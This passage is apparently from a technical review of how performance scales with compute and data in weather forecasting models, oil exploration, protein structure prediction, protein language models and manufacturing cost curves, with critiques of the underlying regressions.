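Google DeepMind's GraphCast, introduced in 2023, was one of the first machine-learned models to beat the best physics-based forecasts on many measures. ECMWF then built its own system, AIFS, began using it for daily forecasts in February 2025, and added an ensemble version in July. Haiden and Chevallier found that AIFS's medium-range errors were typically 5–15% smaller than those of the physics-based model for most variables. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) puts the advantage at 12 to 24 hours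 of skill. At the old rate of one day of skill per decade, that is five to ten years of progress, which would normally come with 10 to 100 times as much computing power.

ECMWF reports that the ensemble version of AIFS runs more than ten times faster than the physics-based system and uses about a thousandth of the energy. Part of the difference comes from AIFS's coarser grid. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, the grid spacing is 31 km in AIFS and 9 km in the physics-based model, so AIFS has about a twelfth as many columns. But under the old relation between accuracy and simulation power, a coarser grid should have made the forecasts worse.

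The design of the network also affects how much computation a forecast takes. GenCast, a later Google DeepMind model, creates an ensemble by diffusion, which turns random noise into a forecast in many small stages, so the network has to run many times for each step forward in time. AIFS needs only one run per step for each ensemble member, and ECMWF says it was also more accurate than diffusion models in tests. The second version of the AIFS ensemble, in use since 12 May 2026, produces 51 forecasts four times a day, each covering 15 days (ECMWF, *AIFS ENS 2.0*).

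The physics-based model is still better at some things. AIFS predicts the position of tropical cyclones more accurately but underestimates their strength. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026), a comparison of wind forecasts, cites scores in which the AIFS ensemble was significantly better in the tropics and the northern hemisphere but worse in the southern hemisphere outside the tropics. ECMWF still needs the physics-based model for fine detail and processes that link the atmosphere with the ocean and land.

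### Did the relation fail, or was the input wrong?

The old relation between accuracy and computing power no longer holds if computing power is measured per forecast. Accuracy rose while the computing power used for each forecast fell, possibly by a factor of a thousand if energy use is a fair guide.

One possible repair is to include the computation used for training. Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026), in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, estimate that GraphCast took about 10²¹ operations to train. Bauer and colleagues describe forecasting computers of 2015 that performed around 10¹⁵ operations per second, and an ECMWF forecasting run that took two and a half hours. A run of that length at that speed would take about 9×10¹⁸ operations, so training GraphCast took as many operations as about 110 runs, or eight weeks of forecasts at two a day.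 Subramanian and colleagues matched GraphCast's accuracy with a simpler network that took 6×10¹⁹ operations to train, or about seven runs. This comparison is rough, because physics-based models usually need more precise arithmetic and computers rarely reach their top speed. Even so, training takes far too little computation to restore the old relation once a model has been in use for a few months.

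Most of the missing input is probably in the training data. AIFS learned from ERA5 data for 1979–2022 and then from ECMWF's operational records for 2016–2022 (Pinnington, 2026, *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction*). ERA5 is a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF produced by running a physics-based model and data assimilation over decades of observations, so the training data contain the results of a large amount of earlier simulation. AIFS also relies on physics-based data assimilation every day for its starting conditions.

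Two failures at ECMWF show how strong this dependence is. AIFS began to predict blobs of rain far from any real weather system after an upgrade to the physics-based model changed the soil moisture in its starting conditions. Pinnington reports that the network had learned a false link between soil moisture and rainfall. In 2026, another upgrade made the starting conditions more accurate, but AIFS forecasts became significantly worse until ECMWF retrained the network on the new kind of data (ECMWF, 2026).

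A better model of forecast accuracy would therefore include the amount of past weather data and the computation used for training and for each forecast. Nobody has fitted such a model to the historical record, and there are too few years of machine-learned forecasts to do it well. NOAA's fit remains a reasonable description of physics-based forecasting up to 2017. But a 2017 estimate of the computing power needed for better forecasts, based on that fit, would have been wrong by several orders of magnitude.

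### Scaling laws for weather models

Researchers have now tested machine-learned weather models in the same way as language models, by training networks of different sizes on different amounts of data. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, trained five designs on the same ERA5 data. Their outcome measure was the average squared error of a six-hour forecast, and for each design it fell as a power law of the amount of data processed:

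| Design | Aurora | AIFS | Pangu | GraphCast | SFNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Fall in squared error per tenfold increase in data | 69% | 65% | 63% | 56% | 54% |
| Fall in typical error (its square root) | 44% | 41% | 39% | 34% | 32% |

For a network of fixed size, training computation is proportional to the data processed, so these exponents also describe how error falls with computation. They imply much faster improvement than NOAA's power law, in which a tenfold increase in computing power cut the error by only 8%, but the two aren't directly comparable. Yu and colleagues measured errors six hours ahead, when the growth of small errors still has little effect on a forecast, and many of their networks were in an early phase of training, when errors fall quickly. They also counted data again each time the network saw it, so the table doesn't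 show how much ten times as much distinct weather data would help.

The main limit on weather forecasting networks may be the amount of distinct weather they can train on. Subramanian and colleagues trained networks with budgets from 6×10¹⁶ to 6×10¹⁹ operations and found that the best network size grew as C^0.584 and the best number of training samples as C^0.431, where C is compute. This is close to the Chinchilla law for language models, in which both grow about equally. They then tested the law beyond the fitted range by training two larger networks, with 5 and 37.5 times the largest of these budgets. Both had higher errors than the law predicted.

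The most likely cause is that the networks had run out of new data. The larger one went through the training set about 14 times and began to fit details specific to those years. Stronger measures to prevent this narrowed the gap between its errors on training data and on new data, but didn't bring the error down to the predicted level.

More data of this kind will arrive slowly. The training set covered the 38 years from 1979 to 2016, so another year of weather adds less than 3%. Under the fitted law, a tenfold increase in compute requires 2.7 times as many samples, and recording the additional weather would take about 65 years. Finer grids could provide more information about each hour. ECMWF is also testing networks that learn directly from satellite and ground observations, without a physics-based reconstruction. Pinnington reports that successive versions improved during 2025.

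The two studies disagree on two points. Yu and colleagues recommend using extra compute mainly for longer training, while the exponents from Subramanian and colleagues slightly favour larger networks. Yu and colleagues also found that wide networks with few layers worked best, but Subramanian and colleagues preferred deeper ones. The studies used different designs and budgets, which may explain both disagreements.

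A design that looks efficient when researchers count operations may still be slow to train. In tests by Yu and colleagues, GraphCast ran at only about 1% of the processor's maximum speed and Aurora at 37%, so the same number of operations would have taken GraphCast about 36 times as long.

### Drilling for oil

Oil companies use simulation to decide where to drill. They send sound waves into the ground, record the echoes and calculate which arrangement of rock layers would produce them. In the late 1970s, computers were too slow to solve the full equations for complicated rock, so companies worked with two-dimensional slices. Three-dimensional modelling became possible by 1982. Thompson and colleagues cite success rates of 70% for wells drilled with three-dimensional methods and 30–35% for wells drilled without them. That gap could partly reflect where companies chose to use three-dimensional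 methods.

They based their own estimate on BP's exploratory offshore wells. A tenfold increase in the company's computing power was associated with a rise of 43 percentage points in the share of wells that found oil or gas, with an R² of 0.85. The fit uses 33 observations, each covering the wells drilled in one year within one range of depths.

The R² is misleading because Thompson and colleagues first removed a time trend. They reasoned that drilling gets harder as companies use up the easiest sites, and estimated that BP's success rate would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year if its computing power had stayed constant. The 85% therefore applies only to the variation left after this adjustment. The adjusted success rates can exceed 100%, and the typical error of the fit is 37 percentage points.

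The size of these two effects suggests a problem with collinearity. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, or 5.3 tenfold increases. At 43 points per tenfold increase, this growth should have raised the success rate by 228 points, while the time trend should have lowered it by 294. A real success rate can't change by more than 100 points. The date accounts for 94% of the variation in the logarithm of BP's computing power, so the regression can produce two huge effects that mostly cancel out. The estimate from changes between observations is half as large, at 22 points per tenfold increase, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 43.

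The result also comes from a single company. Thompson and colleagues had planned to study four, but they left out ExxonMobil and Total, which had too few data points. They excluded Chevron because its success rate dropped sharply in 1992 and often jumped between 0 and 100%, which they considered implausible. Such jumps may be genuine if a company drills only one or two exploratory wells in a year. The data could still be faulty, but excluding a company after seeing its results makes the remaining estimate less reliable.

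BP's success rate also depends on which wells it chooses to drill. When oil prices fall, for example, a company may drill only its most promising sites, and its success rate would rise even if its computers stayed the same. A better test would be to analyse the original seismic data from the same drilled sites with different amounts of computing power, and compare how well each analysis predicts which wells found oil.

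## Protein structure and protein language models: compute scaling in biology

Protein folding is the last of the five fields in which Thompson and colleagues related performance to computing power. Biology also allows a more direct test of whether models of AI progress work in other fields, because researchers have trained language models on protein sequences and fitted scaling laws to the results. Protein language models get steadily better at predicting sequences as they grow, but beyond a certain size, many get no better, or get worse, at predicting what a mutation does.

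### Predicting a protein's shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Measuring the shape in a laboratory is slow, so biologists would like to calculate it from the sequence of amino acids. Trying every possible shape is impractical, since Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate of 10³⁰⁰ possible configurations for a moderate-sized protein.

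Every two years, the CASP contest (Critical Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction) tests how well teams can predict a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. The organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose structures aren't public yet, then compare the predictions with the structures that laboratories have measured. The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. Scorers lay the predicted structure over the measured one, calculate the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their measured positions, and average the four percentages. For example, percentages of 50, 70, 90 and 98 give a score of 77.

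Some protein structures are easier to predict because a related protein with a known structure can serve as a template. The regression uses only the harder cases, those without a template, which CASP calls free modelling.

### Five data points

CASP publishes the scores, but teams rarely report how much computation they used. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers and could work out the computation for only five systems. Their fit is

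score = 1.11 + 6.69·log₁₀(C)

where C is the computation in billions of operations. A tenfold increase is therefore worth 6.7 points, and R² is 0.87. With so few observations, the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from about 2 to 11 points. Gaining another ten points could take anything from eight times to about 90,000 times as much computation.

A power law fits equally well, with an R² of 0.88. The score cannot exceed 100, but neither formula has an upper limit, and the semi-log line passes 100 at less than 100 times the computation of the largest system. One of the five inputs, the computation for Google DeepMind's first entry, AlphaFold 1, is a rough estimate. The researchers set it at four times the computation of a program called ProSPr, and they warn that this might miss much of the training.

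In weather forecasting and oil exploration, computing power rose almost in step with the date, but in this small sample the date explains only 16% of the variation in the logarithm of computation. Changes in method are therefore the larger problem here. AlphaFold 1 predicted the distances between pairs of amino acids and then searched for a structure that fitted them. AlphaFold 2, which won the 2020 contest, used much more computation and a new network that predicts the positions of the atoms directly.

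Scores rose from 65 to 92 while computation grew about 29,000-fold, or 4.5 tenfold increases. If all the methods were equally good, each tenfold increase added six points. If AlphaFold 2's design added 18 points by itself, each tenfold increase added only two. Both explanations fit the first and last scores exactly. We can't use the three systems in between to choose between them, because their methods may have differed too, and a formula with a separate term for each method has more unknowns than observations.

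Later CASP rounds add little evidence about the effect of computing power. AlphaFold 2 had left little room for improvement on single proteins, and from 2022 the contest gave more weight to harder problems, such as complexes of several proteins, which need different scoring measures. Many leading teams also built on AlphaFold 2 itself, so their results aren't independent evidence.

### More computation with the same method

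The same paper contains a less prominent test that avoids the problem of changing methods. Rosetta@home borrows tens of thousands of computers to generate many candidate structures for each protein. Its developers increased the number of candidates and recorded how the score changed:

| | Hard (no template) | Medium | Easy (template) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points gained per tenfold increase in computation | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
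| R² | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The paper describes these gains as 3%, 8% and 6%, but its coefficients are 0.003, 0.008 and 0.006, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, the gain for hard proteins is about a twentieth of the historical slope of 6.7 points. The high R² shows only that nothing else varied during the experiment.

The two slopes measure different uses of computation. Rosetta@home uses it to make more attempts at one protein, while AlphaFold 2 uses most of it for training. The small gains from extra attempts suggest that an older method wouldn't have matched AlphaFold 2's scores even with the same amount of computation, but they don't prove that extra training would also bring small gains.

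### What a protein language model predicts

A protein language model treats each amino acid as a token. Some models predict the next amino acid from the ones before it, as most text models do. Others, such as Meta's ESM-2, learn to predict hidden amino acids, usually 15% of the sequence, from those on both sides. The outcome measure is again the loss. Guessing equally among the 20 amino acids gives a loss of ln(20), about 3.0, and a perplexity of 20.

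The training data don't include descriptions of what each protein does. Developers rely on evolution having removed most of the sequences that don't work, so a model that has learned which sequences are likely in nature should also have learned something about which ones function.

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models*, trained more than 300 models, with up to 10.7 billion parameters, on 939 million sequences. For training budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ operations, they looked for the model size that gave the lowest loss. The table compares their results with the laws for text and weather, where C is compute:

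| Model | Best number of parameters grows as | Best amount of data grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins, next amino acid | C^0.58 | C^0.42 |
| Proteins, hidden amino acids | C^0.78 | C^0.23 |
| Text, 2020 law | C^0.73 | C^0.27 |
| Text, 2022 law | about C^0.5 | about C^0.5 |
| Weather | C^0.58 | C^0.43 |

The scaling law for predicting the next amino acid is close to the 2022 law for text and almost identical to the one for weather. The law for predicting hidden amino acids is closer to the 2020 law for text (*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The training task therefore seems to matter more here than whether the data are proteins, words or weather.

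These exponents are hard to measure precisely because models close to the best size perform almost as well. Cheng and colleagues found that a model could be 80% larger or 40% smaller than the best size without changing the loss by more than 0.01. They also compared two models trained with the same compute, one with 2.8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens and one with 10.7 billion parameters on about a quarter as many. Their perplexities on unfamiliar proteins were 10.33 and 10.21, respectively.

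### How fast the loss falls

The exponents in the table describe how to divide compute. To measure how much compute helps, Cheng and colleagues fitted a power law to the lowest loss at each budget. The exponent was 0.027 for predicting the next amino acid and 0.034 for predicting hidden ones, so ten times as much compute cuts the loss by about 6% and 7.5% respectively. Over the same range of budgets, the 2022 law for text implies a cut of about 13% for each tenfold increase, equivalent to an exponent of 0.06.

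Proteins seem to respond only half as strongly as text, but this formula leaves out the irreducible loss. The study also fitted the full formula used for text, in which α and β are the exponents for model size and data. The last column, αβ/(α + β), is the exponent for compute when the developer divides it optimally:

| Model | α | β | Exponent of the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 2022 law | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
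| Proteins, next amino acid | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Proteins, hidden amino acids | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

By this measure, predicting the next amino acid improves faster than predicting text. Ten times as much compute removes 38% of the reducible loss, compared with 30% for text. Both results can be true if most of the loss for proteins is irreducible. Together, the two fits imply an irreducible loss of about 2.1. At 10²¹ operations the total loss is 2.24, which leaves only 0.14 to remove.

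For hidden amino acids, the same calculation gives an irreducible loss of about zero. That can't be right, because many positions in a protein can evolve to hold different amino acids, so no model could always predict the right one. The data evidently don't determine the irreducible loss well, and the exponents depend heavily on it. So the power-law shape holds for proteins as well as text, but the fitted numbers differ even between two training tasks on the same sequences. *Learning Latent Protein Languages for Autoregressive Generation* (2026) still uses a power law without an irreducible loss, so its exponents will have the same problem.

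A high irreducible loss would also explain why small models can come close to huge ones. Serrano, Ciudad and Molina (2024) found in *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* that the training loss plateaued. Their model with 35 million parameters reached a perplexity comparable to that of ESM-2 with 15 billion, after a single pass through its training data. *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) argues instead that protein models are still undertrained and that further scaling could improve them substantially.

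### Running out of distinct sequences

As in weather forecasting, part of the difficulty is a shortage of new data. ESM-2 trained on nearly a trillion tokens, but its database contained only about 20 billion distinct ones, so it went through them about 45 times. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters repeatedly on a similar database, it began to memorise the sequences. They solved this problem and improved predictions for unfamiliar proteins by adding proteins from metagenomics, which sequences the DNA of whole microbial communities from sources such as soil and seawater.

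*ProteomeLM*, a model that processes all of an organism's proteins together, shows a similar limit at a much smaller size. Its loss followed a scaling law from 5.6 million to 112 million parameters, then got worse at 328 million. Its developers attribute this to overfitting, because the largest version had more parameters than the training set had proteins. They tried several other network shapes at that size and saw similar behaviour early in training.

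The shortage is worse for antibodies, where each training example should contain both chains that form the working molecule. *Data-optimal scaling of paired antibody language models* reports 15 models, one for each combination of five model sizes and three amounts of data. It estimates that an antibody model equivalent to the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 would need about 5.5 million paired sequences. Here the number of paired sequences is a better input than compute, because extra compute can't replace missing pairs.

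### Larger models and the effects of mutations

Biologists usually want to know whether a protein will still work after a change, rather than which amino acid comes next. ProteinGym, a standard benchmark, collects 217 experiments in which laboratories made large numbers of variants of a protein and measured how well each one worked. A language model can rank these variants without seeing any of the measurements. For a change at one position, the score is

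ln(probability of the new amino acid / probability of the original)

If the model gives the original amino acid a probability of 40% and the new one 2%, the score is ln(0.05), or −3.0, which suggests a harmful mutation. The benchmark compares the model's ranking with the laboratory's using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.

*Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared six sizes of ESM-2, from 8 million to 15 billion parameters, on 154 of these experiments. Larger models consistently gave the natural sequences a higher probability, but the 650-million-parameter version ranked mutations better than the 3-billion and 15-billion versions. For PTEN, a widely studied protein, the 150-million-parameter version did best. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with cell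 growth and 0.46 with the protein's stability, while the correlations for the smallest and largest versions were below 0.3.

Other families of models show the same pattern. Pascal Notin, one of ProteinGym's creators, found that performance levels off after about 1 billion parameters and declines after 5 billion, according to a review by arogozhnikov (2026). The reviewer adds that newer models on the leaderboard haven't changed this conclusion. In *Fitness Landscape for Antibodies 2*, which tests properties that matter for turning an antibody into a drug, larger models were no better at predicting binding or clumping and only slightly better at predicting heat stability.

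*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) tested the output of each layer of ESM-2 on ProteinGym. In the smaller versions, accuracy rose fairly steadily through the network. In versions with 650 million or more parameters, accuracy was already good by the middle layers, and the later layers added little.

### Why a lower loss stops helping

The explanation from Hou and colleagues is that larger models become overconfident. As the loss falls, a model gives the original amino acid a higher probability at nearly every position. The invented example below compares a position where most changes do harm with one where most are harmless. It divides the remaining probability equally among the other 19 amino acids:

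| Model | Probability of the original, sensitive position | Mutation score | Probability of the original, tolerant position | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | −0.7 | 6% | −0.2 |
| Medium | 90% | −5.1 | 20% | −1.6 |
| Large | 99% | −7.5 | 98% | −6.8 |

The large model is the best at predicting the natural sequence, but it scores almost every mutation as harmful. This wouldn't lower a rank correlation if the mutations stayed in the correct order, but when nearly all the probabilities are close to 100%, small accidental differences between them can change the order.

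Across the 154 experiments, accuracy was highest when the model gave the original amino acids an average probability of about 30%, and models of all sizes did about equally well near that level. Five models that differed only in the random choices made during training gave noticeably different probabilities for about a tenth of the proteins.

Bias in the sequence databases is another likely cause. Biologists have sequenced some organisms, such as mice and the bacterium *E. coli*, far more than others. A summary of *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling* reports that, after controlling for protein type, the species a protein came from explained 26–69% of the variation in the probability a model assigned to it, depending on the model. A larger model can reduce its loss by learning which species biologists sequence most, but this doesn't help it predict whether a mutation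 is harmful.

More data doesn't always improve protein language models. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) compares 14 models trained in the same way on yearly releases of a database from 2011 to 2024, so only the data changed. According to arogozhnikov, adding newer sequences sometimes made predictions worse. Later releases tended to improve predictions for proteins with many known relatives, as well as predictions of how well a whole organism would grow or survive.

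Related sequences contain information that a general model may never learn. Researchers can line up versions of the same protein from many species and count which amino acids occur at each position. If a position never changes, a mutation there is probably harmful. This count, which uses no neural network, had an average correlation of 0.36 in the tests by Hou and colleagues. RITA, a language model trained on many kinds of proteins, reached 0.37, and EVE, a network trained separately on each family of related proteins, reached 0.41. The largest ESM-2 averaged 0.47 where its probabilities agreed with the patterns in related sequences and 0.23 where they didn't.

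Giving a model a protein's structure can help more than adding parameters. ProSST, which takes structure as an input, topped the ProteinGym leaderboard when arogozhnikov reviewed it. It predicted the effects of mutations best with about 110 million parameters. Larger versions kept getting better at predicting sequences but worse at predicting the effects of mutations.

The review also suggests that text models avoided this problem because people write about almost every task they care about, so ordinary text contains worked examples of the tasks that benchmarks test. Protein sequences come with no such commentary. If this is right, the scaling law for loss transfers to biology, but the link between lower loss and better performance on useful tasks doesn't.

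### Where scale and laboratory data do help

The case against scale is weaker for predicting structure. Cheng and colleagues gave three models further training on several tasks. One was to predict which amino acids touch in the folded protein, and another was to predict how brightly variants of a fluorescent protein glow:

| Model | Training compute (operations) | Contacts | Type of fold | Fluorescence |
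|---|---|---|---|---|
| 470 million parameters | 3×10²⁰ | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| ESM-2, 3 billion | 1.7×10²² | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 10.7 billion | 1.7×10²² | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

ESM-2 used 56 times as much compute as the smallest model and was much better at predicting contacts, but slightly worse at predicting fluorescence. The 10.7-billion-parameter model used the same compute as ESM-2 and beat it on seven of eight tasks, but its training data was also more varied, so size may not be the reason. An earlier study, *Integration of pre-trained protein language models into geometric deep learning networks*, found that larger versions of ESM-2, up to 3 billion parameters, also improved networks that work with protein structures.

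Larger models still do better on viral proteins. Hou and colleagues think this is because the databases contain few of them, so even the largest models haven't become overconfident about their sequences. *ProtLingo* (2026) reports that larger models generally scored best when it compared models on ProteinGym and a second benchmark. *Investigation of Scaling Laws for Encoder-Decoder Protein Language Models*, which covers more than 90 models with up to 5 billion parameters, reports that its scaling results also held on eight practical tasks. Neither result rules out a decline at larger sizes.

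Carlin instead questions the benchmark. He argues that scores on a good benchmark should start to rise early as models train or grow, and he asks whether ProteinGym's experiments have this property. Choosing a test this way is sensible for tracking progress during training. But if researchers dropped every experiment on which larger models did worse, they could no longer discover that scale had stopped helping.

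The strongest evidence for very large models comes from ProGen3, a family of protein-generating models from the company Profluent. The largest has 46 billion parameters, and the training collection contains 3.4 billion proteins (Profluent, *Introducing ProGen3*). Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins*, tested generated proteins in the laboratory and found that larger models produced viable proteins from a much wider range of protein families. Larger models also gained more from further training on laboratory measurements. arogozhnikov notes that performance often peaked at around 3 billion parameters before this further training, but usually kept rising with size afterward. The scores themselves on the ProteinGym benchmark weren't impressive.

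This suggests that large models learn something useful from sequences, but need measurements to apply it to a particular task. Measurements can be valuable even without a larger model. According to arogozhnikov's account of the study of yearly databases, training on laboratory results could replace a decade of collecting natural sequences in one protein family. The number of relevant laboratory measurements may therefore be a better input than training compute for predicting mutations, although we can't tell from one family how widely this applies.

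## Solar panels, batteries and other manufactured goods: cost against time and cumulative production

Costs are easier to compare across fields than chess ratings or benchmark scores, because they have a true zero. Dozens of products also have long cost records, so researchers can test one formula on many technologies.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, who later ran the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its general form, Moore's law is the hypothesis that a technology's cost falls exponentially with time, t:

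c = c₀·e^(−mt)

Theodore Wright proposed a different input in a 1936 study of aircraft. Wright's law is the hypothesis that cost falls as a power law of cumulative production, x, which is the number of units made so far:

c = c₁·x^(−w)

The usual explanation for Wright's law is learning by doing, meaning that manufacturers find cheaper methods as they make more units.

The two laws give the same curve when cumulative production grows exponentially, as Sahal pointed out in 1979. If it grows at a rate g, then m = wg. Suppose cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, which grows by 30% a year. Growth of 30% is 0.38 of a doubling (log₂ 1.3), so cost falls by 1 − 0.8^0.38, or about 8% a year.

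The predictions differ only if growth changes. An analyst who fitted both laws during the years of 30% growth would then forecast:

| New growth in cumulative production per year | 10% | 30% | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in cost, Wright's law | 3% | 8% | 14% | 20% |
| Yearly fall in cost, Moore's law | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |

If production growth dropped to 10% a year for a decade, cost would fall by 26% under Wright's law and by 57% under Moore's. The difference matters to a government considering subsidies for solar panels, because the extra production would make later panels cheaper under Wright's law but have no effect on their cost under Moore's.

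### Forecasting from dates in the past

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared these laws and four variants on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data available at a past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. They repeated this hold-out test from many starting dates.

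| Law | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright, with a one-year delay | Cumulative production | Similar to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Slightly worse at long range |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse at short range |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and annual production | Worse at long range |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Large, erratic errors |

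The Nordhaus formula contains both Moore's and Wright's laws. It fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. Time and cumulative production are collinear in most of these records, so the forecast can go wrong as soon as the relationship between them changes.

Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between the other five laws. Beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

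Errors also grew with the length of the forecast. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from solar panels on homes would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two in either direction. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with an expected error of about a factor of five.

### A random walk with drift

A trend line treats an unusually expensive year as a temporary deviation. When Nagy and colleagues forecast solar prices, the latest prices were above the line, so their forecast began with a sharp drop back to it.

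Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a random walk with drift instead:

ln(cost this year) = ln(cost last year) + μ + shock

μ is the average yearly change, or drift, and is negative for an improving technology. A shock moves the starting point for every later year, so the forecast begins from the latest cost. This version's forecasts were on average more accurate than a trend line's, especially a year or two ahead.

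It also gives a simple formula for the size of the errors. If K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift, and τ is the number of years ahead, the expected squared error in the logarithm of cost is

K²·(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from the error in the estimated drift, which the forecast repeats every year. The two terms are equal when a forecast looks as many years ahead as its data go back, and beyond that point the uncertain trend is the larger problem. With K = 0.15, the value for solar panels, the typical error is:

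| Years ahead | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 yearly changes in the data | 1.2× | 1.6× | 2.3× | 4.5× |
| 33 yearly changes in the data | 1.2× | 1.4× | 1.7× | 2.3× |

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies. They estimated each drift from only five yearly changes, which let them make 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. The errors grew with the forecast horizon τ roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Shocks apparently carry over, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this carry-over and chose its value, 0.63, to match the observed errors. The average from the individual technologies was only about 0.25, so the close match is weaker evidence than it seems.

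The choice of technologies also makes the results look better. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement over their whole record, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and maize. Someone forecasting in the past wouldn't have known which ones to drop. The error figures therefore leave out the risk that a promising technology stops improving.

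Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and Farmer and Lafond estimated a 5% chance that the price would be higher than that in 2030. Even with more than thirty years of data, the formula with their parameters gives a 95% range from 2 cents to $1.13 for 2030, with a median of about 15 cents.

### Why Wright's law wins only slightly

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) repeated the exercise for Wright's law with 51 of these technologies. It related the yearly change in the logarithm of cost to the yearly change in the logarithm of cumulative production. Wright's law again did only slightly better than Moore's, even though it had the advantage of using actual production figures for the forecast years, which a real forecaster would have to predict too.

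This is because cumulative production is very smooth. A factory that doubles its output for one year adds only a little to the total from all previous years. For primary aluminium, yearly changes in the logarithm of production had a standard deviation of 0.256, compared with 0.040 for cumulative production. An input that rises so steadily adds hardly any information beyond the date.

Lafond and colleagues show that erratic growth in cumulative production would help Wright's law by making the estimate of w more precise. Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases in their database to separate the laws. Other studies that Lafond and colleagues cite have mixed results. In a 2008 comparison, Alberth found Wright's law far superior. In 2016, Magee and co-authors found that costs kept falling exponentially in fields where experience, measured by patents, had not grown exponentially. This favours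 time as the input, though patents measure experience rather differently from units made.

Even if Wright's law clearly predicted costs better than other models, that wouldn't prove that production lowers costs. Cheaper products also sell better, so falling costs can cause production to grow. Larger factories, cheaper materials and research may also lower costs during the same years. The best evidence would come from cases where production rose or fell for reasons unrelated to cost, such as a war or a sudden change in subsidies.

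The exponents themselves vary far too much to transfer between products:

| Product | Fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production |
|---|---|
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | 5% |
| Solar panels | 23% |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 38% |
| Transistors | 44% |
| Milk (US) | 83% |

Milk shows a large fall in cost per doubling because its production grew by less than 1% a year. At that rate, the estimated cumulative total takes about a century to double, and a century of ordinary progress adds up to a large fall. Lafond and colleagues also had to estimate how much of each product had been made before their records began, and for slow-growing products this estimate strongly affects the exponent. They think the often-quoted figure of 20% per doubling, which comes from early studies, almost certainly reflects which products people chose to study.

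### Why some technologies improve faster

The yearly rates also differ enormously. Farmer and Lafond's estimates include:

| Technology | Average change in cost per year | Standard deviation of yearly changes (log) |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −57% | 0.83 |
| Hard disks | −44% | 0.32 |
| Transistors | −39% | 0.24 |
| Solar panels | −10% | 0.15 |
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | −4% | 0.05 |
| Milk (US) | −2% | 0.02 |
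| Nuclear electricity | +14% | 0.22 |

Among the technologies that improved, those that improved faster also did so more erratically. A straight line relating volatility to the rate of improvement had an R² of 0.87. Farmer and Lafond had no firm explanation for this, but suggested that risky investments may bring larger gains, or that fast progress may amplify fluctuations.

One theory attributes differences in how quickly costs fall to how many parts of a design depend on each other. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models a technology as a set of components, each with its own cost. An inventor picks a component at random and changes it, which also changes the cost of every component that depends on it. The inventor keeps the change only if the total cost of all the affected components falls.

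Suppose that a component can be changed without affecting any others, and that each attempt gives it a random new cost between 0 and 1. If the current cost is 0.1, one attempt in ten lowers it, and a success halves the cost on average. Successes become rarer as the cost falls, so the cost follows a power law in the number of attempts. Now suppose that changing one component changes three, including itself, and that each currently costs 0.1. An attempt succeeds only if the three new costs add up to less than 0.3, which happens in about one attempt in 220.

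In general the exponent of the power law is 1/(γd), where d is the number of components that each change affects and γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper component. With γ = 1, the fall in cost per doubling of attempts is:

| Components affected by each change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in cost | 50% | 29% | 21% | 13% | 7% |

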